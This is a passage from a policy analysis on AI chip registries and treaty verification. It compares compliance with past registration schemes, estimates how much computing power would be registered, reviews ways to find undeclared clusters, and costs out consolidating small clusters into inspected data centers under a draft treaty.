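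The agency's own cost study is the best guide to the number of owners. In *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, Morris and Thurston (2015) expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015, half of them in the last quarter. They assumed that a fifth of drones were too light to need registering, and that a hobbyist owned 1.5 drones on average. If every drone sold in 2015 was still flying, there were about 850,000 owners and 40% of them registered. But hobby drones crash a lot, and Morris and Thurston assumed that only a tenth of them last into a second year. If only the last quarter's drones were still flying, there were about 430,000 owners and 80% of them registered. Morris and Thurston needed a compliance rate to estimate the costs, and assumed 100%.

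The FAA's later figures don't settle the matter, because the agency estimates the number of drones from registrations, so a drone whose owner never registers is missing from both the estimate and the registration count. A survey by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which avoids this problem, found that one in five drone operators had not registered in the past year. The main reason they gave was that they didn't know they had to, though some may have known and not admitted it.

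The American drone register also shows how registrations lapse. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) reports that more than two million owners had registered by January 2021. In November 2025 the register had 371,334 recreational flyers and 453,635 commercial drones, according to DroneXL (2026). Registration lasts three years, so presumably most of the missing owners gave up the hobby or forgot to renew.

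### Companies, data centers and chemical plants

A reporting rule for companies is a closer comparison for most AI chips. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most US companies to tell the Treasury Department who owns or controls them, so that criminals couldn't hide behind shell companies. Companies formed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025 to report. Willful violators faced civil penalties of up to $591 a day, criminal fines of up to $10,000, and up to two years in prison, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

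Most companies waited to file. Less than two months before the deadline, the Treasury had 6.5 million of an expected 32 million reports, and The Tax Adviser's *BOI update* notes that many of those came from new companies with shorter deadlines. A month later, PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports* put the total at 9.5 million, growing by a million a week. A court suspended the requirement on December 3, but companies filed nearly 4.5 million more reports over the next six weeks, bringing the total to 14.5 million, or 44% of the 32.6 million expected. A lawyer quoted in CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) said many of his clients had already done the work and wanted to be finished with it.

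Nobody knows how high the compliance rate would have gone, because in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the rule against American companies and then exempted them. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) calculates that the exemption covers over 99% of the companies previously required to report. The figures for the remaining foreign companies show how unreliable estimates of the number required to report can be. *FACT Comment on CTA Interim Final Rule* (2025), from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, estimated that at most 11,667 foreign companies still had to report. By the end of the year the Treasury had about 15,000 reports from foreign companies, according to Treasury OIG's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). That would be a compliance rate of nearly 130%, so either the estimate was too low or some companies filed more than once.

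The EU's energy reporting for data centers is an even closer comparison to registering AI chips, since many of the companies that own the chips have to file these reports. Operators of data centers above the 500-kilowatt threshold had to send their first reports by September 15, 2024, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, and each country sets its own penalties. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers, or 35%. Six countries had no usable reports.

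The denominator here is also unreliable, because it comes partly from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily and includes an unknown number of data centers too small to have to report. No country could give the Commission a full count of its own data centers.

Much of the failure was the governments' fault. Dietrich (2024), in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*, wrote two days after the deadline that most countries had not yet given operators the identification numbers they needed to report. Those countries also weren't enforcing the deadline. Germany and the Netherlands already had national laws with earlier dates, and 65% of their data centers reported (73% in Germany), compared with 23% in the rest of the EU. France reached 50% without an earlier law, so enforcement isn't the whole explanation.

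Some operators also lacked the information. Of the data centers that filed reports, more than half rent space to other companies, and their operators may have no right to disclose what the tenants' servers do. A chip registry would have the same problem if it relied on building operators. Even among the data centers that filed, the Commission's analysts found consistent figures for only 77%.

Chemical plants have the strictest rules of the three. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare industrial sites that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, so each government must collect declarations from its own companies. A country's first declarations are due 30 days after it joins. Many countries were late. The United States didn't declare its industrial sites until 2000, because Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998. That law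 set fines of up to $5,000 for failing to report and $25,000 for refusing an inspection. Roughly 5,000 declared plants are now open to international inspection. Nobody has a reliable count of the plants that companies should have declared and didn't, so the compliance rate is unknown.

| What owners had to register | Registered | Estimated total | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns, Connecticut | 50,242 | 115,000–400,000 | 13–44% |
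| Guns, New York | 44,485 | 1–4 million | 1–4% |
| Gun owners, Illinois | 35,224 | under 100,000 to 480,000 | 7% to over 35% |
| Guns, Canada | about 7 million | 8 million to 16 million or more | under 45% to about 90% |
| Hobby drone owners, US | 342,000 | 430,000–850,000 | 40–80% |
| Companies, US | 14.5 million | 32.6 million | 44% |
| Data centers, EU | 770 | 2,199 | 35% |
| Chemical plants | about 5,000 | unknown | unknown |

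### What seems to raise compliance

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate causes, but they do suggest some.

Severe penalties don't seem to raise registration much unless owners expect to be caught. New York threatened prison and had the lowest registration rate. An upstate politician quoted by PolitiFact said some counties had seen only one arrest under the act in four years. A chip registry's biggest advantage would probably be that the owners are few and visible. Germany's energy regulators can see a data center from the road, while a rifle in a closet is almost impossible to find.

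A chip registry could also use manufacturers' and dealers' invoices to write to each buyer by name and list the serial numbers it expected them to declare. None of the three states had a list of who owned the guns in question, so officials could only advertise the deadline and wait. Letters would help reach owners who didn't know they had to register, which was the main problem among British drone operators. A Connecticut gun group likewise said that most residents hadn't heard of the new law, according to PBS's *Connecticut gun owners rush to register firearms before the new year* (2013). Officials could also use the invoices to estimate what share of the chips sold had been registered.

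Making registration easy helps, but only if owners don't mind registering. Drone registration took about five minutes by the agency's estimate, and Illinois let gun owners register online, but the results were very different. Complicated questions put people off. The Treasury had to answer more than 120 frequently asked questions about its company reports and opened over 355,000 help requests, often because owners couldn't tell who counted as having "substantial control" of a company. A chip registry should be easier, since reporting a serial number doesn't require judgment.

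None of these cases shows what happens when owners depend on the manufacturer. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds install its tracking software may provide the first real evidence, because a neocloud that refuses could lose its supply of new chips. Drones give some indication of what owners do without such pressure. A separate US rule requires drones to broadcast their identity. Rupprecht Law, a law firm that represents drone operators, looked at registered drones from four manufacturers and found that owners had almost never bought the add-on transmitter when the manufacturer hadn't built the feature in. Since these owners had registered their drones, it is evidently much easier to get owners to fill in a form than to change the device.

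A registry could also benefit owners. American lenders already file public notices of their claims on business equipment, because a lender who doesn't may lose out to other creditors if the borrower goes bankrupt. If courts gave similar priority to claims on registered chips, banks would insist that neoclouds register their chips before borrowing. Buyers of used chips might also want a registry entry as proof that the seller owned the chips and hadn't smuggled them.

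The table shows how far each condition seems to hold for different owners. The entries are judgments based on the assumption that registration carries some benefit of this kind.

| Condition | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | Universities and firms with their own servers | Brokers and dealers | Holders of smuggled chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to see | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
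| In sellers' records | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Under false names |
| Depends on the vendor | Yes, except for its own chips | Yes | Only until the warranty ends | If it sells new chips | No |
| Gains from registering | Some | Yes, with lenders | Little | Yes, with buyers | Only through an amnesty |
| Low cost per chip | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, because stock changes constantly | Yes |
| Little fear of losing the chips | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

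Big companies that dislike a registry are more likely to fight it in court or in Congress than to ignore it. The company ownership register was collecting a million reports a week when a judge stopped it, and the Treasury dropped most of it three months later. Canada's gun registry covered most of the country's guns, by the government's figures, when Parliament abolished it. A chip registry could fail in the same way even if most owners complied.

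### Will they take the chips later?

Gun owners also often said they refused because they thought a list of guns would help the government take them. GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) found this view among critics of the New York law, and one owner told the station that neither he nor his friends would register. A lawyer in Hudson Valley One called the low registration numbers a "massive act of civil disobedience", because gun owners had paid close attention to the law and could hardly have missed it. Of the state's 62 counties, 52 passed resolutions against the law.

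The fear has some basis. All three states let owners keep registered guns, but Giffords, a gun control group, notes that Connecticut forbids owners to transfer most of them and extended its ban to more guns in 2023. In 2020 Canada banned about 1,500 models, including the AR-15. Owners had always had to register AR-15s, so the police knew where to send them letters about the ban.

Chip owners could make a similar argument. Aarne and Petrie want a registry partly because it would make later controls easier, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues moves directly from an inventory to monitored facilities.

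The fear that registration will lead to confiscation will probably matter less for chips than for guns. Most chip owners are businesses that hold the chips to make money, so a promise of fair payment would ease much of their worry, whereas many gun owners object on principle. Chips also lose value quickly, so their owners have less to lose with each passing year.

A government could further reduce owners' fear of seizure by passing a law that bars officials from using the registry to seize chips without a new act of the legislature, and that guarantees compensation for any chips seized. This promise is credible if the registry is meant to catch smugglers, but much harder to make honestly if it is meant to prepare for an international limit on AI, which might well require owners to give up or move their chips. Owners would also know that a later legislature could change the law.

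### How much computing power would be registered

The share of owners who register their chips can be very different from the share of computing power that is registered. Suppose each group *i* has a share *mᵢ* of the owners and a share *wᵢ* of the computing power, and registers a fraction *rᵢ* of its chips. If owners who register are about as large as the others in their group, the share of owners registered is the sum of *mᵢrᵢ*, and the share of computing power registered is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ*.

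At the end of 2025, the seven largest companies had 15.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power outside China, and everyone else there had about 2.6 million, leaving out smuggled chips. Nobody has counted the other owners, but suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 mid-sized ones with 2,300 H100-equivalents each and 10,000 small ones with 30 each. The seven companies would then make up less than 0.1% of owners and hold 86% of the computing power. The small owners would make up 91% of owners and hold 1.6%.

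In each scenario below, all seven of the largest companies register, and their percentage is the share of their chips that they declare correctly. The pessimistic scenario assumes that mid-sized firms register at the EU data centers' rate of 35% and small holders at roughly the rate of New York's gun owners. The middle scenario uses rates close to those of German data centers and US companies. The optimistic scenario assumes that small holders register at the rate from the British drone survey, and that letters based on sellers' records get nearly all mid-sized firms to register.

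| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven largest companies | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Mid-sized owners | 35% | 75% | 95% |
| Small holders | 5% | 45% | 80% |
| **Owners registered** | 8% | 48% | 81% |
| **Computing power registered** | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| **Unregistered H100-equivalents** | 2.1 million | 0.9 million | 0.25 million |

Even if small holders complied at the same rate as New York's gun owners, the registry would cover 89% of the computing power, although 92% of chip owners would have ignored the law.

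Getting more mid-sized owners to register would make the most difference. In the pessimistic scenario, raising their registration rate from 35% to 75% would add 920,000 H100-equivalents, while getting every small holder to register would add 285,000. Errors by the largest companies matter too, because one percent of their computing power is 157,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what all 10,000 small holders have together. Officials would do better to check the largest companies' lists carefully and pursue neoclouds that don't answer than to focus on universities.

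In the middle scenario, the unregistered chips would still be enough for 28 clusters of 32,000 H100s. Counting the chips in China, which other governments couldn't compel anyone to register, would lower the registered share of the world's computing power from 95% to about 87%.

Some of the unregistered chips would be more worrying than others. The 157,000 H100-equivalents missing from the largest companies' lists would mostly be missing because of clerical errors, such as mistyped serial numbers or chips left out while in repair, and would be in buildings that officials already know about. Another 575,000 would belong to about 250 mid-sized owners, and sellers' invoices should identify most of them. The last 165,000 would be spread among 5,500 small holders, most of whom probably forgot to register or didn't bother. But the calculation assumes that owners who don't register are typical of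 their group. Someone collecting chips for a secret project has more reason than anyone to stay off the list, and would at first look like any other firm that hadn't registered.

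## How would undeclared chips be found?

Officials would find most undeclared chips by reading invoices, because most owners who fail to register have no reason to hide anything. Deliberately hidden chips are harder to find, and the chance of finding them depends mainly on how many there are, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs its own electrical substation, while 16 fit in a single rack.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as smaller clusters come to matter. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored facility or halt production at the few factories that make AI chips, but they can't act against a building they don't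 know exists. But a government that tracked every new chip would need only one thorough search, because the hidden stock could only shrink afterward.

### Invoices and accounts

Officials would start with the sellers' records from the census and contact buyers who had declared no chips. Scher and colleagues would also use records from startups such as Cerebras that make their own AI chips. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

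Financial records can help find some undeclared chips. Buying 1,000 H100s costs about $30 million and powering them costs over $1 million a year, so auditors can check whether a company's accounts make sense without undeclared chips. Lenders' public notices of their claims on equipment may also list clusters that the owners didn't declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that suppliers of specialized data center equipment know who their customers are.

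They treat all these records as supplements, along with satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites, because a determined state could evade any of them. But that would usually involve more people, any of whom might reveal the evasion.

### Why satellites lose sight of small data centers

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images of AI data centers. If it can't find a site that way, it searches for the address in documents such as building permits. Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs for estimating the smallest site that satellites can detect.

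Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Ten thousand H100s and their servers give off roughly 10 megawatts of heat and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That is 5 kilowatts per square metre, about five times what full sunlight delivers. Operators often remove this much heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 10 megawatts this way takes about 4 litres a second, or 360 tonnes a day.

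Cooling towers and the large chillers that go with them are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of large towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100s produces about 1 megawatt of heat, which operators typically remove with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning, so a satellite image shows nothing distinctive.

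The best evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

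The limit also depends on the type of chip. An A100 uses nearly twice as much power as an H100 for the same amount of computing, so 10 megawatts of A100s provide only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. This makes clusters of old chips somewhat easier to find. For Blackwell chips, which do more work per watt than the H100, the limit is above 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Public mapping is still far from covering every site of 10 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant AI computing power.

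Electricity records could help find undeclared chips, because a cluster in constant use draws nearly the same power day and night, while an office uses much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and the US government has identified 137 of those mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every data center above 10 megawatts, but they couldn't realistically visit all the smaller ones, let alone the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as 100 H100s.

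### Informants

A large cluster needs builders, cooling engineers and operators, and any of them could reveal it in an interview or come forward on their own. Training a model also takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

If *n* people know about a hidden cluster, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, the chance is 94% for 287 people and 18% for 20. The real chance is probably lower, since the people in a secret project are likely to be unusually loyal or afraid. AI systems are also doing more of the research, so future projects may need fewer people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews cheap and quick to set up, but say it is unclear how well they would work.

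Rewards could make people more willing to report. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill, would pay informants 10–30% of any fine over $1 million that resulted from their information about illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, leaving the House to act, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill is modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

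The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, cites a March 2025 case in which an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million worth of AI servers. IAPS concedes that rewards for informants would work less well against small foreign resellers, because the rewards are a share of the fines collected and US officials may struggle to collect fines from these resellers.

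The rewards would also do little to reveal small holdings. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a fine over $1 million generally requires a sale worth more than $500,000, about the price of 16 H100s. The bill doesn't cover chips that an owner bought legally and failed to register, so a registry law would need its own rewards. And nobody can fine a foreign government for a secret project. For such projects, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

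### Watching the illegal trade

Anyone collecting undeclared chips has to get them from somebody, so Scher and colleagues would have officials monitor black markets and repair shops, and pose as buyers or sellers in sting operations. Prosecutors are already pursuing large smuggling cases. In October, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a technology company owner, whom it accuses of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). That would be about 10,000 chips at the price per chip in the Supermicro case.

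Market surveillance works best when chips are being bought and sold, and is much less useful for finding a server that its owner bought three years ago and has kept ever since.

### Detection by size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven methods are at different cluster sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The table includes the eight that involve searching. In each pair, the first rating is for a government searching its own territory and the second is for one state checking another. "Good" means very useful, "some" means useful but unreliable, and a dash means they don't list the method as useful at that size.

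| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers' records | good / good | good / good | good / good | some / good | some / good |
| Inspections | good / good | good / good | good / good | good / good | some / some |
| Satellite and aerial images | good / good | good / good | some / some | – / – | – / – |
| Electricity use | some / good | some / good | – / – | – / – | – / – |
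| Interviews and human intelligence | good / some | good / some | good / some | good / some | some / some |
| Whistleblowers | some / good | some / good | some / good | some / good | some / good |
| Black market monitoring | – / – | – / good | some / good | good / good | good / good |
| Sting operations | – / – | – / – | – / – | good / – | good / – |
| **Days to reach 10²⁴ operations** | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |

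These ratings are judgments that nobody has tested by setting up hidden clusters and sending inspectors to look for them. Some seem generous. Inspections get a "good" for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, but inspectors first need a reason to visit the right building. Sellers' records get a "good" for checking a rival at every cluster size, but the United States would depend on Chinese records to trace Huawei chips sold within China.

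The last row shows how long each cluster would take to reach the training limit in the draft treaty. Inspectors who took a month to find a cluster of 1,000 chips would be too late to stop a training run from reaching the limit, although they could still seize the chips. They would have almost four months to find a cluster of 100 chips before it reached the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about size. They think sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If someone does try to conceal them, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their analysis builds on the treaty proposal, so the two sources aren't independent.

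Several weak methods can together give a reasonable chance of detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that no single method is foolproof but that each can cover gaps in the others. Spreading chips across many small sites also carries a risk for the owner. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a year, officials would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, and the records or staff there might lead them to the rest.

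### Searching at home and checking a rival

A government searching its own territory can order sellers and electricity companies to hand over records, and can get warrants to enter buildings. Those hiding chips from it are mostly private owners with limited means. One state checking another has a harder job, because the government that controls the police and the records may itself be hiding the chips. The state doing the checking also has to become confident that there are no secret sites, which it can't prove by listing the buildings it has inspected.

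*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, within a few years, states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. One of its schemes relies partly on monitoring hardware installed in data centers. This hardware can't reveal sites that don't have it, so states would have to look for secret sites in other ways, including spying.

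Arms control treaties have long allowed some intelligence gathering. Agreements from SALT I to New START let the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, monitor each other with satellites and other national means, and forbade them to interfere with that monitoring. Baker and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues want states to start gathering intelligence on each other's clusters before any agreement takes effect.

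Military sites are the hardest to check. Even a state that obeyed the agreement would have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a weapons laboratory or command center, so the other side would learn little from a refusal. Suppose an honest state would refuse 80% of the time and a cheating one always would. If the other side had put the chance of cheating at 5%, a refusal should raise that to only about 6%. Heavy security and high electricity use are also normal at many bases, and staff who talk to foreigners may go to prison. Even if inspectors found AI chips, the military might have a lawful use for them, so the agreement would have to require states to declare military clusters too.

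The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. Any member state can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse, though it may cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors looking for AI chips could accept similar limits, since they only need to check whether a room contains racks of accelerators. But as Scher notes, no state has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a major power would let the inspectors in.

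### The smallest holding a government could police

Between rival states, inspectors could probably enforce a duty to declare clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents if no state tried to hide them. If one did, the lowest enforceable threshold might be closer to 100,000. Good intelligence could lower either threshold, but a treaty shouldn't depend on it.

Within its own borders, a government could probably enforce registration down to about 100 H100-equivalents, which would cost around $3 million new. Below that, it would increasingly rely on a complete chain of invoices, an informant or a lucky sting. Scher considers clusters of fewer than 8 H100-equivalents effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Such clusters can still matter to a treaty that restricts research. By an estimate he cites, developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to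 work out about half the new methods in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For most registries, though, the practical limit is about 16 H100-equivalents, below which a government can enforce registration only against owners whose names it already has.

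## Could older chips be confined to licensed or inspected data centers?

If AI chips could legally run only in approved data centers, inspectors would have far fewer buildings to search. Owners would keep legal title to their chips but use them remotely. Most of the world's AI computing power could stay where it is, because it sits in large data centers that a government could license. Small clusters would have to move, which would be slower and more expensive than the main proposal implies.

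### Licensing a site or moving the chips

A license would let an operator keep running AI chips at a site as long as it declared them, admitted inspectors and met security rules. Governments already supervise some private businesses this closely. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, so stationing two inspectors at each would take 670 to 2,650 people.

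Doing the same for 10,000 small owners would take 20,000 inspectors, most of whom would each watch only one room, and this is the main reason to move small clusters. A university would ship its servers to a larger data center, and its researchers would log in from campus. Unlike a cloud customer, the university would still own the servers and could take them back if the law changed.

### Article V of the draft agreement

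The fullest proposal is Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its first six paragraphs set out the following rules:

- Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors must have access, which might mean being able to reach the chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.
- Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are, but their owners can't link them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.
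- Each government has 120 days to find, list and consolidate its clusters. Nobody may split up a cluster to escape the rule, so a university with 64 H100s couldn't give 16 to each of four departments.
- Other member states may monitor the process through inspections and custody records, and by accompanying officials when chips move.
- Governments update their lists every 90 days. The lists include the network links between chips as well as serial numbers and locations.
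- Governments give 14 days' notice before any chips move, and the technical body has to approve the move.

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with added cameras, seals and guards. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move. The draft is less clear about clusters in between, but they could presumably stay if inspectors could secure the building.

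The 16-H100 limit covers more old chips than it first appears to, because the definition of a cluster also limits total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Three servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each would exceed that memory limit, although they have less computing power than eight H100s. Chips in different buildings also count as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second. Many campus networks are faster than that, so ten laboratories with one H100 server each might together exceed the limit.

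### Why 16 chips?

The threshold comes from a calculation of training time. If *N* chips each have a rated speed of *s* operations per second and run at a fraction *u* of it, they complete *C* operations in

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

seconds. Sixteen H100s at half their rated 8-bit speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, but only 7.3 days to reach 10²², the point at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. An owner with 16 chips could therefore train small models freely.

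A lower threshold would be safer, but it would affect more people and be even harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might still have to lower the threshold to eight. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even clusters of 16.

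The opposite objection is that a limit of 16 is far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s a thousand years. Even if training became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need 25 years, so a limit of 64 might seem safe enough.

But 64 H100s could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in six months. MIRI sets that limit well below the computation used to train today's most advanced models because nobody knows how much a dangerous model would need, and because training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect. The underlying disagreement is about how large a training run to allow. In the formula, the number of exempt chips (*N*) rises in proportion to the computation limit (*C*), so a government willing to allow runs of up to 10²⁵ operations could exempt clusters of 160 chips, and a forbidden run on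 one of them would still take two years.

The calculation also assumes that owners don't pool their clusters. Barnett notes that AI companies keep publishing better ways to train one model across separate sites. The draft's memory limit is meant to make this harder. If the limit failed, governments could lower the threshold again or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

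### 120 days or two years

Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the threshold. But an appendix to the same proposal has a slower timetable:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Main steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Inspectors go to the sites, and the chips keep running there |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Officials find the sites through sellers' records and interviews |
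| Over 100 | Day 100 | Clusters below 1,000 are moving to secured facilities |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | Officials track down the remaining clusters |

Article V requires governments to finish consolidating chips by day 120, so a government that found its last 50-chip cluster in the tenth month would breach the treaty despite being ahead of the timetable. One way to reconcile the two would be to give owners 120 days to declare their chips and officials two years to find undeclared ones, but Article V requires consolidation to be finished by day 120 too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation could take longer if the receiving facilities need more space.

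The paper mentions the obvious solution, writing separate deadlines for each cluster size into the treaty, but raises the concern that this would give states more time to hide chips. That risk is real. A cluster just under 100 H100-equivalents could finish six training runs of 10²⁴ operations before the end of the second year, and one just under 1,000 could finish eight before day 100. At first these runs would probably do little harm, because developers have already released models trained with several times as many operations. A 120-day deadline that every large country missed would be worse, because the United States and China would each have grounds to accuse the other of cheating.

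### Space, power and old servers

Data centers in North America have very little room for extra chips. Batson (2026), in *North America Data Center Report*, finds that 1% of their 39 gigawatts is vacant, or about 390 megawatts. If the world has 10,000 small owners with 30 H100s each, as in the earlier illustration, their 300,000 chips would draw about 380 megawatts in standard servers, nearly all of that free capacity. Many of the owners would be on other continents, which would reduce the demand in North America, but many would also have A100s, which use more power for the same amount of computing.

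The free capacity is in small, scattered blocks that are of little use to a big cloud company but might each fit a university cluster. But hundreds of clusters in hundreds of buildings would be almost as hard to inspect as before, and Article V lets the technical body demand fewer sites.

New construction won't help much within two years. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that North America had 66 gigawatts under construction in mid-2026, but tenants had already claimed 95% of it and most new customers were signing up for 2028. According to Batson, connecting a new data center to the grid takes four years or longer on average in much of the continent. Under a treaty, companies that couldn't train larger models would need less space, which might relieve the shortage, but probably not by day 120.

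Older servers are also hard to place. Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, as much as a rack of ordinary servers. The newest AI data centers are built for liquid-cooled racks of about 100 kilowatts, while most A100 and H100 servers are air-cooled. CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026) describes air-cooled buildings in which a few AI racks use most of the power and leave part of the floor empty. These buildings have room for old servers but may not have the electricity to run them. Preparing a space for a new tenant used to take weeks and now takes several months.

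### What it would cost to move 64 chips

Suppose a university has 64 three-year-old H100s in eight servers. Each server weighs up to 130 kilograms and takes up eight of the 42 slots in a typical rack, according to Nvidia. Five would fit in a rack but would draw 51 kilowatts, so the university would probably put two in each of four racks. Davy's *Data Center Relocation Budget Tool* cites an undated survey in which the average move cost $10,000 per rack, or $120,000 in total. At $10,000 per rack, moving four racks would cost $40,000, but small moves also have fixed costs, including insurance and temporary equipment, so the range below goes up to $120,000.

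The eight servers draw up to 82 kilowatts. For a space of that size, Batson gives an average rent of $334 per kilowatt per month with electricity included, or about $327,000 a year. The university would save about $78,000 a year in electricity on campus. If the move took two weeks, renting chips of the same kind elsewhere during that time would cost $45,000 at the December 2025 price of $2.10 per chip per hour.

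| | First year | Later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving | $40,000–120,000 | – |
| Two weeks of rented chips | $45,000 | – |
| Space and electricity | $327,000 | $327,000 |
| Electricity saved on campus | −$78,000 | −$78,000 |
| **Total** | **$334,000–414,000** | **$249,000** |

At a 30% annual fall in price, the cluster would be worth about $660,000 by now, so two years' rent would nearly equal its resale value. If the servers had to shut down at the deadline on day 120 but the new space wasn't ready until day 180, renting substitutes for those 60 days would cost another $190,000.

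Universities could save money by sharing a larger space. An earlier edition of CBRE's *State of the Market* gives a rate of $196.25 per kilowatt for 250 to 500 kilowatts, apparently without electricity. At that rate, the extra cost in later years would fall to about $190,000. But some landlords now make tenants pay for at least 60–85% of the power they reserve, so a university whose cluster is idle in summer would pay for power it didn't use. CBRE also reports that landlords increasingly want tenants with strong credit, which most universities have but a startup with three old servers might not.

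Scher and colleagues suggest subsidizing electricity to encourage owners to cooperate. If a government paid the whole extra cost of hosting, it would spend about $3,900 per chip each year, or $1.2 billion for 300,000 H100s. The big cloud companies spend far more than that on data centers, but it is a lot for a program that would cover less than 2% of the computing power outside China.

### Data that has to stay on site

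Some owners bought their own servers so that their data wouldn't leave the building. A hospital may have promised patients that their scans would stay on site, or a laboratory may have signed a contract that names the machines it can use. US health privacy law lets hospitals use outside data centers under contract, so in many cases the obstacle is an agreement that the hospital could renegotiate. That would probably take more than 120 days if thousands of patients had to consent again.

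Someone with physical access to a server has more ways to steal its data than a remote attacker does. The H100 can protect data while processing it, but the A100 lacks most of that protection, so the older chip is riskier to keep in someone else's building. Large datasets are also slow to move. Sending 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 22 hours, which is tolerable once but not for a lab whose microscope produces that much data every day.

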